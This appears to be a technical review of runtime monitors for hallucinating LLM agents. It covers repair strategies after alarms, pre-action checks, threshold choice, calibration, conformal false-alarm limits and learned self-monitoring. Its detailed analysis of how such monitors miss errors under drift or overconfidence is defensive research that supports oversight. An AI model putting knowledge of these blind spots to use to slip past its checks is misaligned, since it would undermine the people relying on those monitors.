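Dubey's repair experiment gives the clearest evidence about what to do after a flag. Small agents collected figures with tools and reported a total. One check recomputed the total from the tool results, and another confirmed that the agent had made every required call. Together they caught 96% of the failures and flagged none of the 63 sound runs, while the statistical monitor caught 54% of the failures and flagged 17% of the sound runs. On 120 later runs, the same two checks caught 93% of the failures and flagged none of the 64 sound runs. With no false alarms in 127 sound runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.4%.

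The harness then rewound 55 failed runs to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, and let it continue from there. A plain retry recovered 16% of them. Telling the agent which check had failed, without any values, recovered 45%. Adding the values recovered only 36%, although almost half of those messages contained the correct total. The success rate over all 120 tasks rose from 52% to 73%, and the repairs did not break any sound runs.

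In Vasudev and colleagues' terms, d was zero here, so intervention would be worthwhile at any failure rate. However, the tasks were narrow, and few real tasks have an answer that ordinary code can recompute. The harness can't check the total until the agent has stated one, so the check happens after the work is finished but before the user sees it, and only the repair goes back to the middle of the run.

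Repairs after live alarms worked less often. In 25 further runs, Dubey planted five kinds of failure and had the harness attempt a repair after each alarm. A retry fixed four of the five cases of goal drift and nothing else. When the tool was broken, the agent fetched the same broken result again. When the agent was caught in a loop, stopping was the useful response, and it ended the run after ten steps instead of 30.

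The response therefore has to fit the cause. *Sentry* (2026), a repair system that shares its name with the software company, uses the type of failure to decide whether to intervene and which repair to try. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) advises developers to try lighter responses before undoing the task or calling a person. In these lighter responses, the harness asks the agent to reflect and retry, restarts it from the faulty step with corrected context, or adds guidance.

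- **Retry:** this suits a slip in reasoning or a tool that failed once. In the chiller run, the harness could have run the anomaly detector again.
- **Retrieve evidence:** this suits a guess about a fact. One of Vasudev and colleagues' agents first answered that Nick Carter had released more solo albums than Brady Seals, but looked it up after an interruption and corrected itself.
- **Undo:** this removes the false claim from the context as well as reversing the action, but it works only if the harness can restore the earlier state.
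- **Ask a person:** this suits a doubt that the system can't settle, but it is slow. Badave and colleagues' reviewers spent 8 to 12 minutes on each run.
- **Halt:** this suits a loop or a tool that stays broken. If the detector had returned nothing again, the agent should have reported that it had no result.

False alarms matter most when a person has to deal with them. If each one takes ten minutes to review, a monitor that interrupts 10% of 1,000 clean runs creates about 17 hours of review, and one that interrupts 92% creates about 153 hours.

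### A low-code agent that hands over to a person

Xu (2025), in *Agentic Metacognition*, tested a monitor that calls for human help. The main agent runs on a low-code platform, where people build software with little programming. The monitor follows the agent's plan, recent actions and next tool call. It hands the task to a person when the agent repeats the same call too often (three times, for example), when the task looks too complex or risky for the agent, or when a task or tool call takes unusually long. The person also receives the history, any partial results and an explanation of what went wrong.

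The success rate was 75.8% in 512 runs without the monitor and 83.6% in 517 runs with it. The average run took 12.3 times as long with the monitor.

The handovers can't explain the improvement. At the first success rate, 517 runs would produce about 392 successes, but the monitored agent had 432. Only three runs led to a handover, and one of those succeeded. A gap this large is unlikely to be chance, so the two sets of runs probably differed in some other way that Xu doesn't describe.

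The delay is just as hard to interpret. The average run took about 10 microseconds without the monitor and 123 with it. No language model can answer in 10 microseconds, so the timings probably don't include any model calls. The monitor added about a tenth of a millisecond, which nobody would notice in a real run.

The triggers also don't detect hallucination. They respond to loops, slowness and difficult tasks, and none of them compares the agent's claims with its evidence. The summarizing agent in the chiller run repeated no calls and gave its false answer immediately, so it probably wouldn't have set off any of them. Xu tested only one predefined kind of failure and left hallucination to future work.

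### Strict checks before actions that can't be undone

Developers can handle steps differently depending on whether mistakes can be fixed later. Most of an agent's steps read files, run searches or draft text, and a later check can correct mistakes in them. After a payment, an email or a command to a machine, a check can only detect the damage. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) cites InferAct, a system that looks for actions that may not match the user's intentions and corrects them before they run.

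Running strict checks only just before irreversible steps reduces false alarms. If two of 50 steps are irreversible, a check that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps interrupts about 10% of clean runs. A check on all 50 steps would need a false positive rate of 0.2% to interrupt as few. The developer can also use a slower monitor, such as a strong judge model or repeated sampling, because it runs twice instead of 50 times. By the time an agent is ready to act, the record also usually contains more evidence than at the start.

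The check can be strict because a wrong payment does much more harm than a needless pause. If it does 100 times as much harm, the agent should pause whenever the chance of an error is above about 1%. But such a low threshold requires a well-calibrated confidence score, and many agents are badly overconfident.

Badave and colleagues' reviewers sorted 179 hallucinations by the part of the step in which they appeared: 70 in actions, 58 in responses, 40 in thoughts and 11 in observations. Checks before each action and response would therefore cover the parts where 128 of them appeared, although many of the 70 actions were probably harmless requests for data.

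Late checks let the agent waste steps on a false premise. They also depend on the developer having listed every action that can't be undone, and they can fail if they rely on the agent's own summary. A check could stop an unfounded inspection order after the chiller run only by going back to the detector's output and finding it empty.

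## Why can a threshold tuned on a benchmark fail on other tasks?

A developer has to choose a threshold before any of these checks can run, usually on tasks with known answers. Zhang and colleagues, for example, choose τ by testing values on validation data, and it is typically 0.8 or higher. A threshold chosen this way suits the errors, scores and costs of the tasks used to choose it, but any of four changes can make it a bad choice for other tasks. Recalibration, which refits the scores to cases with known outcomes, only partly fixes this.

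| What changes | Effect on a fixed threshold | Can recalibration repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Errors become rarer or more common, so a flag means something different | Partly: it corrects the probabilities, but rare errors still bring more false alarms for each real one |
| Position of the scores | The same kind of step gets a higher or lower score | Yes, if the order of the steps stays the same |
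| Discrimination | The scores of right and wrong steps overlap more | No |
| Costs | A missed error or a check costs more or less than before | No: the developer has to work out a new τ |

### When errors become rarer

Suppose a monitor catches 70% of hallucinated steps and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. These are the counts for 1,000 steps:

| Hallucinated steps | Real errors flagged | Sound steps flagged | Share of flags that are right |
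|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 140 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 64% |
| 2% | 14 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 12.5% |

The monitor separates steps equally well in both rows, so the difference comes entirely from the base rate. The base rate may differ even more between a benchmark and real use, since most of the AssetOpsBench runs contained a hallucination and a company is unlikely to keep using an agent that hallucinates that often.

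If only the base rate has changed, a developer can correct the probabilities without new scores:

new odds of error = old odds of error × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

If a step has a 50% risk of error on a benchmark where 20% of steps are wrong, its odds of error are 1. On a task where 2% of steps are wrong, the odds fall to 1 × (0.0204 ÷ 0.25) = 0.082, a risk of about 7.5%.

This correction makes the probabilities accurate, but it doesn't restore the 64% precision. Reaching 64% at the lower base rate, while still catching 14 of the 20 errors, would require a monitor that is much better at distinguishing errors from sound steps. It could flag only eight of the 980 sound steps, a false positive rate of 0.8% instead of 10%.

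### When the scores move

Suppose an agent's confidence is normally distributed, with mean 0.85 and standard deviation 0.04 on sound steps, and mean 0.75 and standard deviation 0.06 on wrong ones. A monitor that flags any step with confidence below τ = 0.80 catches 80% of the wrong steps and also flags 11% of the sound ones.

Suppose a new prompt or a new version of the model raises every rating by 0.05. The same threshold then catches only 50% of the wrong steps and flags 0.6% of the sound ones. The AUROC stays at 0.92 because the ratings still rank the steps in the same order, so an engineer who tracked only the AUROC would miss the problem. Raising τ to 0.85 restores both original rates. If the ratings had fallen by 0.05 instead, the monitor would catch 95% of the wrong steps but flag half of the sound ones.

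Confidence scores can also shift during a run. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration separately at several points in runs of up to 50 steps. Averaging over all the points hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs. Only some runs reach step 40, so early steps make up most of a pooled sample. A threshold tuned on short benchmark tasks may therefore miss errors late in longer tasks, even with the same model and prompt.

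### When right and wrong steps look more alike

Suppose the sound steps in the example above keep their mean of 0.85, but the wrong steps on a new task average 0.82 instead of 0.75. The AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.66, and a τ of 0.80 catches only 37% of the errors. A developer could catch 80% again by raising τ to 0.87, but the monitor would then flag 69% of the sound steps. Recalibration can't help, because it gives steps with the same score the same new probability.

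*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared two signals for a monitor that stops a solution to a maths problem as soon as one step scores below a fixed threshold. One signal was a score from a separate model trained to grade reasoning steps. The other was the lowest token probability in the step, which needs no extra model. With about 30% of correct solutions stopped in each case, the grading model caught more than 90% of the wrong ones and the token probabilities caught about half. The team had tuned both thresholds on labelled solutions to the same kind of problem, so the difference comes from the signal.

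### When mistakes cost more

A threshold also depends on what is at stake. Suppose a check costs c, an undetected error costs L, and a check repairs a share r of the errors it meets. If the agent's confidence in a step is p, checking it prevents an expected loss of (1 − p) × r × L. The check is worth its price when that exceeds c, which means when p is below

τ = 1 − c ÷ (r × L)

Say a check takes one minute and always repairs the error, so c and r are both 1. If an error wastes 10 minutes, the agent should check every step with a confidence below 0.90. If the same error sends a technician to the wrong machine and wastes 100 minutes, the threshold τ rises to 0.99, even though the model and its scores haven't changed. If checks repair only half of the errors, the threshold for the 10-minute error drops to 0.80, because each check saves less time on average.

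By the same rule, a monitor can be worth having even if most of its flags are false alarms. If a missed error wastes 10 minutes and a check takes one minute, flags save time on average when more than 10% of them are right. The monitor whose flags were right only 12.5% of the time would use 112 minutes on checks and save 140.

The formula assumes that a check never turns a right step into a wrong one, which the interventions that Vasudev and colleagues tested often did. If checks spoil a share d of sound steps, at the same cost L, the threshold becomes

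τ = (r × L − c) ÷ ((r + d) × L)

τ can't exceed r ÷ (r + d), however large L is. With d at 5% and r at 1, τ for the 100-minute error falls from 0.99 to 0.94. If a harness spoils about as many steps as it repairs, high stakes don't justify intervening on steps that are probably right, but they are a reason to find a better response, such as asking a person.

The consequences of an error also vary within a run, because some steps are easier to undo than others. Lin and colleagues therefore argue for comparing the expected result of intervening with that of continuing, instead of looking at risk alone. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets a separate threshold and permitted risk for each kind of field in a tool call, and it can block one field without rejecting the whole call. A developer could use this to allow less risk in a payment's recipient than in its reference line.

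### Writing the threshold into the test

Many benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. They argue that this scoring rewards models for guessing and helps to explain why hallucinations persist after training.

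They propose explicit confidence targets. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and to expect a penalty of t ÷ (1 − t) points for a mistake. "I don't know" scores zero. A model with confidence p then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is above t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

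This is equivalent to the rule for deciding when to check a step. At t = 0.9, declining to answer loses one point if the answer would have been right and avoids a nine-point penalty if it would have been wrong. In the 10-minute example, a check wastes one minute if the step is sound and saves nine, net of the minute it takes, if the step is wrong. Both thresholds are 0.90. Ordinary scoring has no penalty for wrong answers, which corresponds to t = 0, so a developer who tunes an agent for the highest score on such a benchmark is tuning it for tasks where a wrong answer does no more harm than no answer.

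Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to base the penalties on real harms, which differ between problems, applications and users. They would accept fairly arbitrary values of the threshold t if the instructions state them. That is reasonable for a public leaderboard, but a company with one agent and one job can at least estimate its own costs. It could also compare the agent's accuracy and error rates at several values of t to see whether the agent becomes more careful when mistakes carry a larger penalty. This is worth testing before relying on a stated threshold, because GPT-4o only loosely followed the confidence levels that Kumaran and colleagues stated in its prompt.

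The cost rule needs well-calibrated confidence, and coarse ratings cause a further problem. An agent that rates its confidence in increments of 0.05 has no value between 0.95 and 1, so a τ of 0.99 makes it check every step it rates below 1. In tests on competition mathematics, *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that coarse stated confidence made accuracy change in jumps as the target moved, while scores from a probe allowed finer control.

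### Refitting the scores with Platt scaling

Platt scaling, a method from 1999, turns a raw score s into a probability with an S-shaped curve:

probability of being right = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(a × s + b)))

The developer collects cases with known outcomes and chooses the constants a and b that make those outcomes most likely. With a = 20 and b = −15, for example, a rating of 0.80 becomes 73% and a rating of 0.85 becomes 88%.

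If every rating then rises by 0.05, the old curve assigns an 88% probability of being right to steps that are right only 73% of the time. Refitting the curve lowers b to −16 and corrects the estimate. If errors instead fall from 20% of steps to 2%, refitting raises b by about 2.5. In this model, both changes affect only b, so a developer can keep the old a and re-estimate only b from the new cases. That still requires labels, and when 2% of steps are wrong, a reviewer has to read about 500 to find ten errors.

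Platt scaling keeps the steps in the same order as long as a is positive, so it leaves the AUROC unchanged. This is why it nearly eliminated GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error on programming tasks without making bad patches easier to find. The average probability matches the actual success rate on the cases used for fitting, but there is no such guarantee for new cases, where the result depends on whether the curve has the right shape and the cases are similar to those used for fitting. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), which presents an agent that hands difficult steps from a small model to a larger one, makes the same point about two related methods, which aim for good calibration on average but don't limit how often the agent sends a step to the wrong model.

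Even perfect calibration doesn't limit false alarms. If 40% of runs succeed and a monitor gives every run a 40% chance of success, a rule that stops runs below 50% would stop every successful one.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction can limit false alarms. In its original form, it produces a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The same reasoning can set a monitor's threshold, using the ranks of scores instead of a fitted curve.

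Suppose a developer records the highest risk score in each of 99 sound runs and sets the alarm threshold at the 95th lowest of these peaks. If the next sound run comes from the same source, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the order (ignoring ties). Five of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. This holds for any score, however badly calibrated, and for any shape of distribution.

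The argument holds only if the old runs and the new one are exchangeable. *COINS* (2026) gives the standard definition, that the cases have the same joint distribution in every order, so the distribution of scores can't depend on which run came last. If production tasks are harder and even sound runs get higher risk scores, the new run will rank near the top more often than it would under exchangeability. In the earlier example, a threshold of 0.784 flags 5% of sound steps. If sound steps have 0.05 lower confidence in production, the same threshold flags 35% of them. This breaks the 5% limit, and the failure would go unnoticed without labels from production.

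The basic guarantee is also an average, over new runs and over the calibration sets that a developer might have happened to collect. One unlucky set can give a worse threshold. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, use a stricter version, which keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α for all but a small share δ of possible calibration sets. The number of sound runs it needs is at least

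n = ln(δ) ÷ ln(1 − α)

The method needs at least 59 sound runs when α and δ are both 5%, and 299 when α is 1% and δ stays at 5%. If the agent succeeds on 30% of its tasks, a developer has to label about 200 runs to get 59 sound ones. With too few sound runs, the method sets an infinite threshold and never raises an alarm.

A threshold set to limit false alarms doesn't depend on the base rate of errors, because the developer calibrates it only on sound runs. But the limit doesn't ensure that the monitor catches any errors, since random scores or a monitor that never fires could also meet it. The developer can instead limit missed errors by calibrating on failed runs, but then a weak signal will cause many false alarms. Conformal prediction doesn't determine what the limit should be, so the developer has to choose it, and the choice should depend on how much harm false alarms and missed errors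 cause.

### Steps that depend on each other

The ranking argument doesn't work if a developer treats the steps of one run as separate cases, because each step depends on the ones before it. Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to show why good scores for single steps don't guarantee a good score for the whole run. Suppose one toss decides both steps of a two-step run. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 50% is perfectly calibrated for each. Multiplying the two gives a 25% chance that both succeed. But the real chance is 50% if both steps succeed on heads, and zero if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

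For any two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ, the chance that both succeed is

p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂))

If two steps each succeed 90% of the time and the correlation ρ between their successes is 0.5, both succeed 85.5% of the time, compared with 81% for independent steps. In household tasks from ALFWorld, Lin and colleagues found a positive link between the success of a step and the success of all the steps before it, so multiplying the success rates of single steps underestimated how reliable runs were. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) raises a similar problem for systems that pass a question from one model to the next. Checking each stage separately may not control the risk of the whole procedure.

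A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk among the steps. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) builds on it because it is valid however the steps depend on each other. With a 10% limit over 50 steps, each step gets 0.2%, so the monitor rarely fires. When errors tend to occur together, as the paper reports for its pipelines, the real risk is below the limit and the correction restricts false alarms more than necessary. A conformal threshold of 0.2% also requires at least 499 labelled cases for each step.

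The ranking example above avoids the problem by making the whole run the unit. Its 99 cases are 99 runs, each with one peak score, and the steps inside a run may depend on each other in any way. Sadhuka and colleagues set their threshold in this way. Instead of using the raw scores, they train a small classifier for each step to predict failure from the scores so far, then compute

evidence of failure = (odds of failure given the scores) × (overall odds of success)

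The second factor cancels the base rate in the calibration data, leaving only the information the scores add. The team reports that, on six datasets, the method raised fewer false alarms and caught more failures than simpler rules did. When Schirmer and colleagues repeated the comparison on mathematics problems, the method caught more wrong solutions, but a single threshold on the raw score caught them earlier, after about half of the steps. One variant of the method also exceeded its false-alarm limit with one of the two models.

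### When production keeps changing

Treating a run as one unit deals with dependence inside the run but not with a change in the runs themselves. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, tried to handle both. They give each step a risk score between 0 and 1 and combine the scores:

run score = 1 − (1 − S₁) × (1 − S₂) × … × (1 − S_T)

The harness accepts the run if this score is at or below a threshold. Otherwise, it searches again, abstains or calls a person. The threshold is the highest that keeps accepted failures in the calibration runs below a target, after a small correction for sample size.

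This kind of guarantee depends on the base rate. If five of 100 calibration runs fail and the target is 8%, the harness can accept every run, because (1 + 5) ÷ 101 is 5.9%. If 30% of runs then fail in production, it will accept those failures too. The run score also rises with the number of steps. Twenty steps with a risk of 0.02 each give 0.33, and 50 give 0.64, so a threshold of 0.4 would accept the short run and reject the long one even though their steps are equally risky.

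The method allows for drift by giving more weight to calibration runs that resemble the current ones. Opoku and Banahene tested it on tasks where searching for evidence suddenly became harder. The target was 8%. Each cell shows accepted failures after the change, followed by the share of all runs in which the harness intervened.

| Test | Score for the final answer only | Score for the whole run | Whole run, adjusted for drift |
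|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated chain of tools | 10.4%, 56.8% | 1.3%, 64.3% | 0.6%, 67.7% |
| Finding evidence for SQuAD questions | 31.7%, 45.1% | about 0%, 68.4% | about 0%, 68.6% |
| Scripted question-answering agent | 12.2%, 58.8% | 1.0%, 55.0% | 1.0%, 58.1% |

Most of the improvement came from scoring the whole run, and the adjustment for drift made little or no difference. Part of the gap comes from how failure is defined. A run with unsupported evidence counts as a failure even if its final answer is right, and a score for the final answer can't be expected to catch that. The whole-run methods stayed far below 8% by intervening in more than half of the runs, which few users would tolerate.

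Once production has drifted, the exact guarantee no longer applies. Opoku and Banahene replace it with an approximate one, whose limit rises with the distance between the calibration runs and the current ones. How much it rises depends on how fast the failure rate can change with that distance, which a developer has to estimate from old data. In their own audit, accepted failures were only 0.3%, but the estimated margin for drift and limited data was 0.675, more than eight times the target, which makes the limit too loose to give any assurance. They present the margin as a warning and advise developers to respond to a large one by abstaining more, collecting new calibration runs or sending cases to a person.

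A harness that repairs runs also creates drift. Calibration runs recorded without repairs represent a production run only up to its first alarm. After that, the agent is working from a corrected or rewound history that the calibration set doesn't contain, so the limit on false alarms no longer applies. A developer who wants a guarantee for later alarms has to collect calibration runs with repairs switched on.

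## Does learned self-monitoring carry over to new tasks and to production?

Setting a new threshold for every task takes many labelled cases. A model that could learn once to judge its own reliability on any task would need far fewer. Experiments suggest that only part of this skill carries over. A model trained to predict its accuracy on some subjects can also estimate, on new subjects, how strongly it favours one answer, but it is worse at estimating whether that answer is right. There is less evidence from production, because companies tend to describe how they check their agents but not how many errors the checks catch.

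### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, trained ten open-weight models to estimate, before answering a multiple-choice question, their chance of getting it right. They used MMLU-Pro, which covers subjects from law to physics, the medical question set MedMCQA, and their own arithmetic set. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

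The fixed list of options made the training target easy to compute, since it was the probability the model gave to the correct option. The team added LoRA adapters and a linear probe on the model's last layer, then trained both to bring the probe's output close to this target. With the adapters switched on, the model can rate questions but can no longer answer them, so an agent would have to switch the adapters on for each rating and off again to act.

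Yax and colleagues split the questions into training and test sets by topic. The MMLU-Pro test set contained all the questions on history, philosophy and computer science, and the models trained on the other eleven subjects. For medicine, the test topics were ophthalmology, physiology and skin. The team searched 10,000 random splits for one that put about 90% of the questions in training and kept the models' accuracy similar in both sets, so that harder test questions would not explain worse ratings.

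Before training, the percentages the models stated barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the average correlation on the held-out topics was 0.73. Part of that gain may come from the change of method, since the earlier correlation used percentages the models stated and the later one used a probe.

### Being sure and being right

The researchers then compared the trained ratings with a second quantity, output consistency, which measures how far the model concentrates its probability on one option:

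consistency = 1 − H ÷ ln(M)

H is the entropy of the probabilities across the options, and M is the number of options. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the 97% option is right, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. A rating that follows consistency is high in both cases.

On new medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's ratings correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model gave high ratings to many questions on which it reliably picked the wrong option, and it never rated its chance of being right below 25%, the level of random guessing. On arithmetic, its ratings correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

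The table shows averages for all ten models. Each figure is the ratings' correlation with accuracy minus their correlation with consistency, so a negative figure means the ratings followed consistency more closely.

| Trained on | Tested on | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro or medicine | All the test sets | −0.13 |
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and medicine | −0.14 |

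Arithmetic, the apparent exception, used test questions that were similar to the training data. The held-out category was easy multiplication, and the training set contained harder multiplication as well as easy addition and subtraction. When the same models rated questions from the other two sets, their ratings followed consistency again. Across 38,581 test questions, the ratings followed accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to the training data.

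The models learned to follow consistency early in training. Later, their ratings of the MMLU-Pro and medical training questions came to match their accuracy almost perfectly, while their ratings of new topics still followed consistency. The models seem to have memorized which training questions they get wrong. Yax and colleagues compare this to "third-person" knowledge, which an outside observer could gain by watching the model's results, and call the reading of consistency "first-person".

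These differences suggest that a confidence threshold would stop an agent that hesitates between two readings of a tool's output but miss one that is sure of the wrong reading. They don't show how good the ratings are on an unfamiliar subject, because ratings can correlate more with consistency than with accuracy and still correlate only weakly with both.

The experiment used small models and single questions, so larger models that reason before they rate themselves may learn something more useful. Agents also rarely choose from a list of four options, and consistency is harder to define without such a list.

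### Self-knowledge or a guess about difficulty?

A model could predict its accuracy without examining its internal states, by learning that long questions or obscure names usually lead to errors. In their survey of metacognition, Liu and colleagues cite a stricter definition of introspection as knowledge that comes from internal states and that an outside observer can't get.

Yax and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the ratings draw on something internal. One is that the ratings transfer from arithmetic problems to medical questions. The two share few surface features, so a model that had learned only the typical wording of difficult sums should have little basis for its ratings in ophthalmology.

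The other is a second probe, placed in the middle of the network and trained from scratch. The last layer feeds directly into the answer probabilities, so a probe there might follow consistency only because it reads a nearly finished answer. On MMLU-Pro and medical questions, the middle probe followed consistency just as strongly relative to accuracy, which counts against that explanation. Its ratings were worse overall, with an average correlation with accuracy of 0.55. On arithmetic, accuracy's advantage over consistency almost disappeared, falling from +0.27 with the last-layer probe to +0.02 with the middle one.

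Neither result rules out that the model relies on surface cues. Some cues, such as how similar the options look, may carry over between subjects, and a middle layer can represent them as well as a late one. The results lack a comparison with a separate model that predicts the trained model's accuracy and consistency from the question alone. If that separate model did equally well, the results would not be evidence that the trained model has private knowledge. Ackerman's games came closer to such a test because he controlled for visible cues such as topic and length, and he found that the remaining self-knowledge was weak.

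For a developer, the source of a rating matters mainly when the task changes. A guess about difficulty that works on medical questions may fail on invoices, where different things are hard.

### Changing the format

The smallest format change in Yax and colleagues' experiment was the number of answer options. Models trained on arithmetic with either four or ten options tracked their accuracy on both versions, but the two versions contained the same sums.

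Larger changes reduce performance more. Obeso and colleagues' probes lost about 0.10 in AUROC when they were trained on short answers and tested on long ones. Changing the rating scale can also matter. Liu and colleagues report that when models rate their confidence from 0 to 100, more than 75% of the ratings fall on three values, and that a scale from 0 to 20 separates right answers from wrong ones better. A developer who switches from the 100-point scale to the 20-point scale therefore can't set the new threshold by dividing the old one by five.

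It may also matter whether models are asked to judge themselves before or after answering. In Cacioli's battery of tests, models could withdraw an answer after giving it, and in a separate task they could ask for a hint or decline before answering. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best of the 20 models at withdrawing wrong answers, but in the separate task it answered 98.6% of the items directly. Cacioli concludes that Sonnet monitors its answers but doesn't use that ability to plan ahead.

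The scoring suggests a simpler explanation. A correct direct answer earned one point, an answer with a hint earned at most half a point, and declining earned a quarter. Answering directly was therefore the best choice whenever the model's chance of being right was above 50%. Sonnet scored 0.91 on this task, so it had little reason to ask for a hint. A test of whether it knows when to ask would need questions it usually gets wrong.

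### The same model in six domains

Cacioli's battery also shows how far self-monitoring varies by domain. Its six tasks cover learning made-up words, judging factual claims, understanding what speakers mean, attention, comparing numbers, and the decision about hints. Cacioli didn't train the models for any of them, so the battery tests whether the ability that a model already has is a general one. The main measure is the withdraw delta:

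withdraw delta = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn

A model that withdraws answers at random has an expected delta of zero. Eight of the 20 models averaged at least 15 percentage points over the first five tasks, with Sonnet highest at 39.4, but only two of the eight stayed selective on all six tasks. Twelve of the 20 models behaved differently in different domains. Sonnet's delta ranged from 8.3 points on made-up words to 93.0 on numbers, and that of Zhipu AI's GLM-5 ranged from zero on factual claims to 59.1 on understanding speakers.

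These swings are less reliable than they look, because accurate models make few mistakes to withdraw. Sonnet got 97.7% of the 88 number items right, so it made two mistakes. Its delta of 93.0 fits withdrawing both of them and six of the 86 right answers. On made-up words, its figures fit withdrawing two of 13 wrong answers. If Sonnet were equally likely to withdraw a mistake in both tasks, a difference this large would still occur about 6% of the time. GLM-5's 59.1 fits withdrawing three of five mistakes.

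The classification is also fragile. Moving the cut-offs by five points puts 9 or 10 of the 20 models in a different group, although Cacioli describes the cut-offs as stable. Each model was tested on each item only once, so some of the variation between domains is probably noise.

The result was clearer on six items about made-up words, which Cacioli designed to mislead. Of the 20 models, 17 got all six wrong, kept every answer and bet that every one was right. The accuracy figures imply that the exceptions were DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so all eight of the models that were best at withdrawing wrong answers were among the 17. Six items are very few, but the failure resembles the one Yax and colleagues found in trained ratings, where the models could not recognize the mistakes they were sure about.

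A developer can't solve this by choosing the most accurate model. The correlation between accuracy and self-monitoring is 0.16, so they are closer to unrelated, although Cacioli describes their rankings as largely inverted. Larger models don't reliably monitor themselves better either. On factual claims, the delta rose with size from 17.1 to 27.7 points in the GPT-5.4 family but fell from 30.1 to 11.2 among the Qwen models. The largest Qwen model was a coding model, so size was not the only difference.

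Liu and colleagues found only early evidence on whether language models' self-monitoring is general, and it came from another of Cacioli's studies. In that study, too, how well the models monitored themselves depended on the subject.

### Moving a threshold between benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues' dual-process agent solved between 87.1% and 92.1% of its household tasks at every threshold τ from 0.80 to 0.95, so its success on that benchmark doesn't depend much on the exact value. This doesn't show that the same τ would suit other work, because every threshold was tested on the same tasks.

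How often the agent reflects is also less stable than its success rate. If every rating fell by 0.05, a threshold τ of 0.85 would flag the same steps that 0.90 flagged before, and the agent would reflect about twice as often.

A direct test of transfer would be to choose the threshold τ on one benchmark and use it unchanged on another. Zhang and colleagues did not keep τ fixed across all their benchmarks, using 0.95 for research tasks instead of their default of 0.85. The evaluation of HalMit, the system that maps an agent's known failures, comes closer to this test. HalMit beat its rival on three other subjects using the similarity threshold that had worked best on questions about inheritance. But each subject had its own map, so only the threshold had to transfer, and it is unclear whether the same value was best for the other three.

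### How companies check their agents

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams whose agents had real users. They based their main results on the 86 survey responses about agents in production or pilot use. They collected the data between April and November 2025, so practice may have changed since.

Their findings help explain why trained self-monitoring would be hard for these teams to adopt. Of the 20 teams, 17 used closed models, whose activations they couldn't read with a probe. Fourteen did no fine-tuning, and teams told the researchers that fine-tuned models need costly retraining whenever the underlying model changes. Fifteen had no benchmark with expected answers, so they lacked the most obvious data for tuning a threshold.

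Teams relied on short runs and human review instead. According to the survey, 68% of the agents take at most ten steps before a person steps in, and 47% take fewer than five. Of the 31 people who answered a question about evaluation, 74% said people check the outputs, 52% used a judge model and 42% used rules. Many used more than one method.

Confidence thresholds do appear in some of the interviews. In the teams that used judge models, the judge scored each response, and the system sent low-scoring responses to an expert. People also reviewed a random share of the high-scoring ones. One of these teams runs an agent that prepares insurance approval requests for clinicians. The judge is a separate model from the agent, and it scores each response after the agent has written it.

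Pan and colleagues describe this routing but don't say how many errors it catches or how many sound responses it sends to experts. The teams themselves may not know these numbers. The insurance agent's developers, for example, learn about some mistakes only when an approval is late or someone loses money.

IT-Online's *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents* (2026) cites a larger survey from October 2026, Cisco's *Splunk State of Observability 2026*, which covered 2,050 people in ten countries. It reports that 85% of IT and engineering staff think visibility into AI hallucinations is important, while 58% claim to be effective at it. The survey did not measure how effective they are. Cisco owns Splunk, which sells monitoring software, so it benefits if companies believe they have a gap to fill.

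The 58% figure is the respondents' opinion of their own effectiveness at seeing hallucinations. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, describes it as the share who can "reliably catch" a hallucination, which is a stronger claim than Cisco's. In the same survey, 56% said they couldn't measure things like the quality of a model's responses. If everyone answered both questions, at least 14% said they were effective at seeing hallucinations but couldn't measure such things, so it is unclear how they judged their effectiveness.

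Vendors' guidance is more specific about when to check. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation* recommends checking an agent's output before the system stores it in memory, where other agents would treat it as fact. One product scores the output against a reference text and rejects it if it scores too low, and a judge model also checks complex cases. Both checks can happen mid-run. If either finds a problem, AWS advises rechecking everything the agent stored in that session and warning the other agents. Other recommendations, such as searching the logs for references to things that don't exist, apply after the run.

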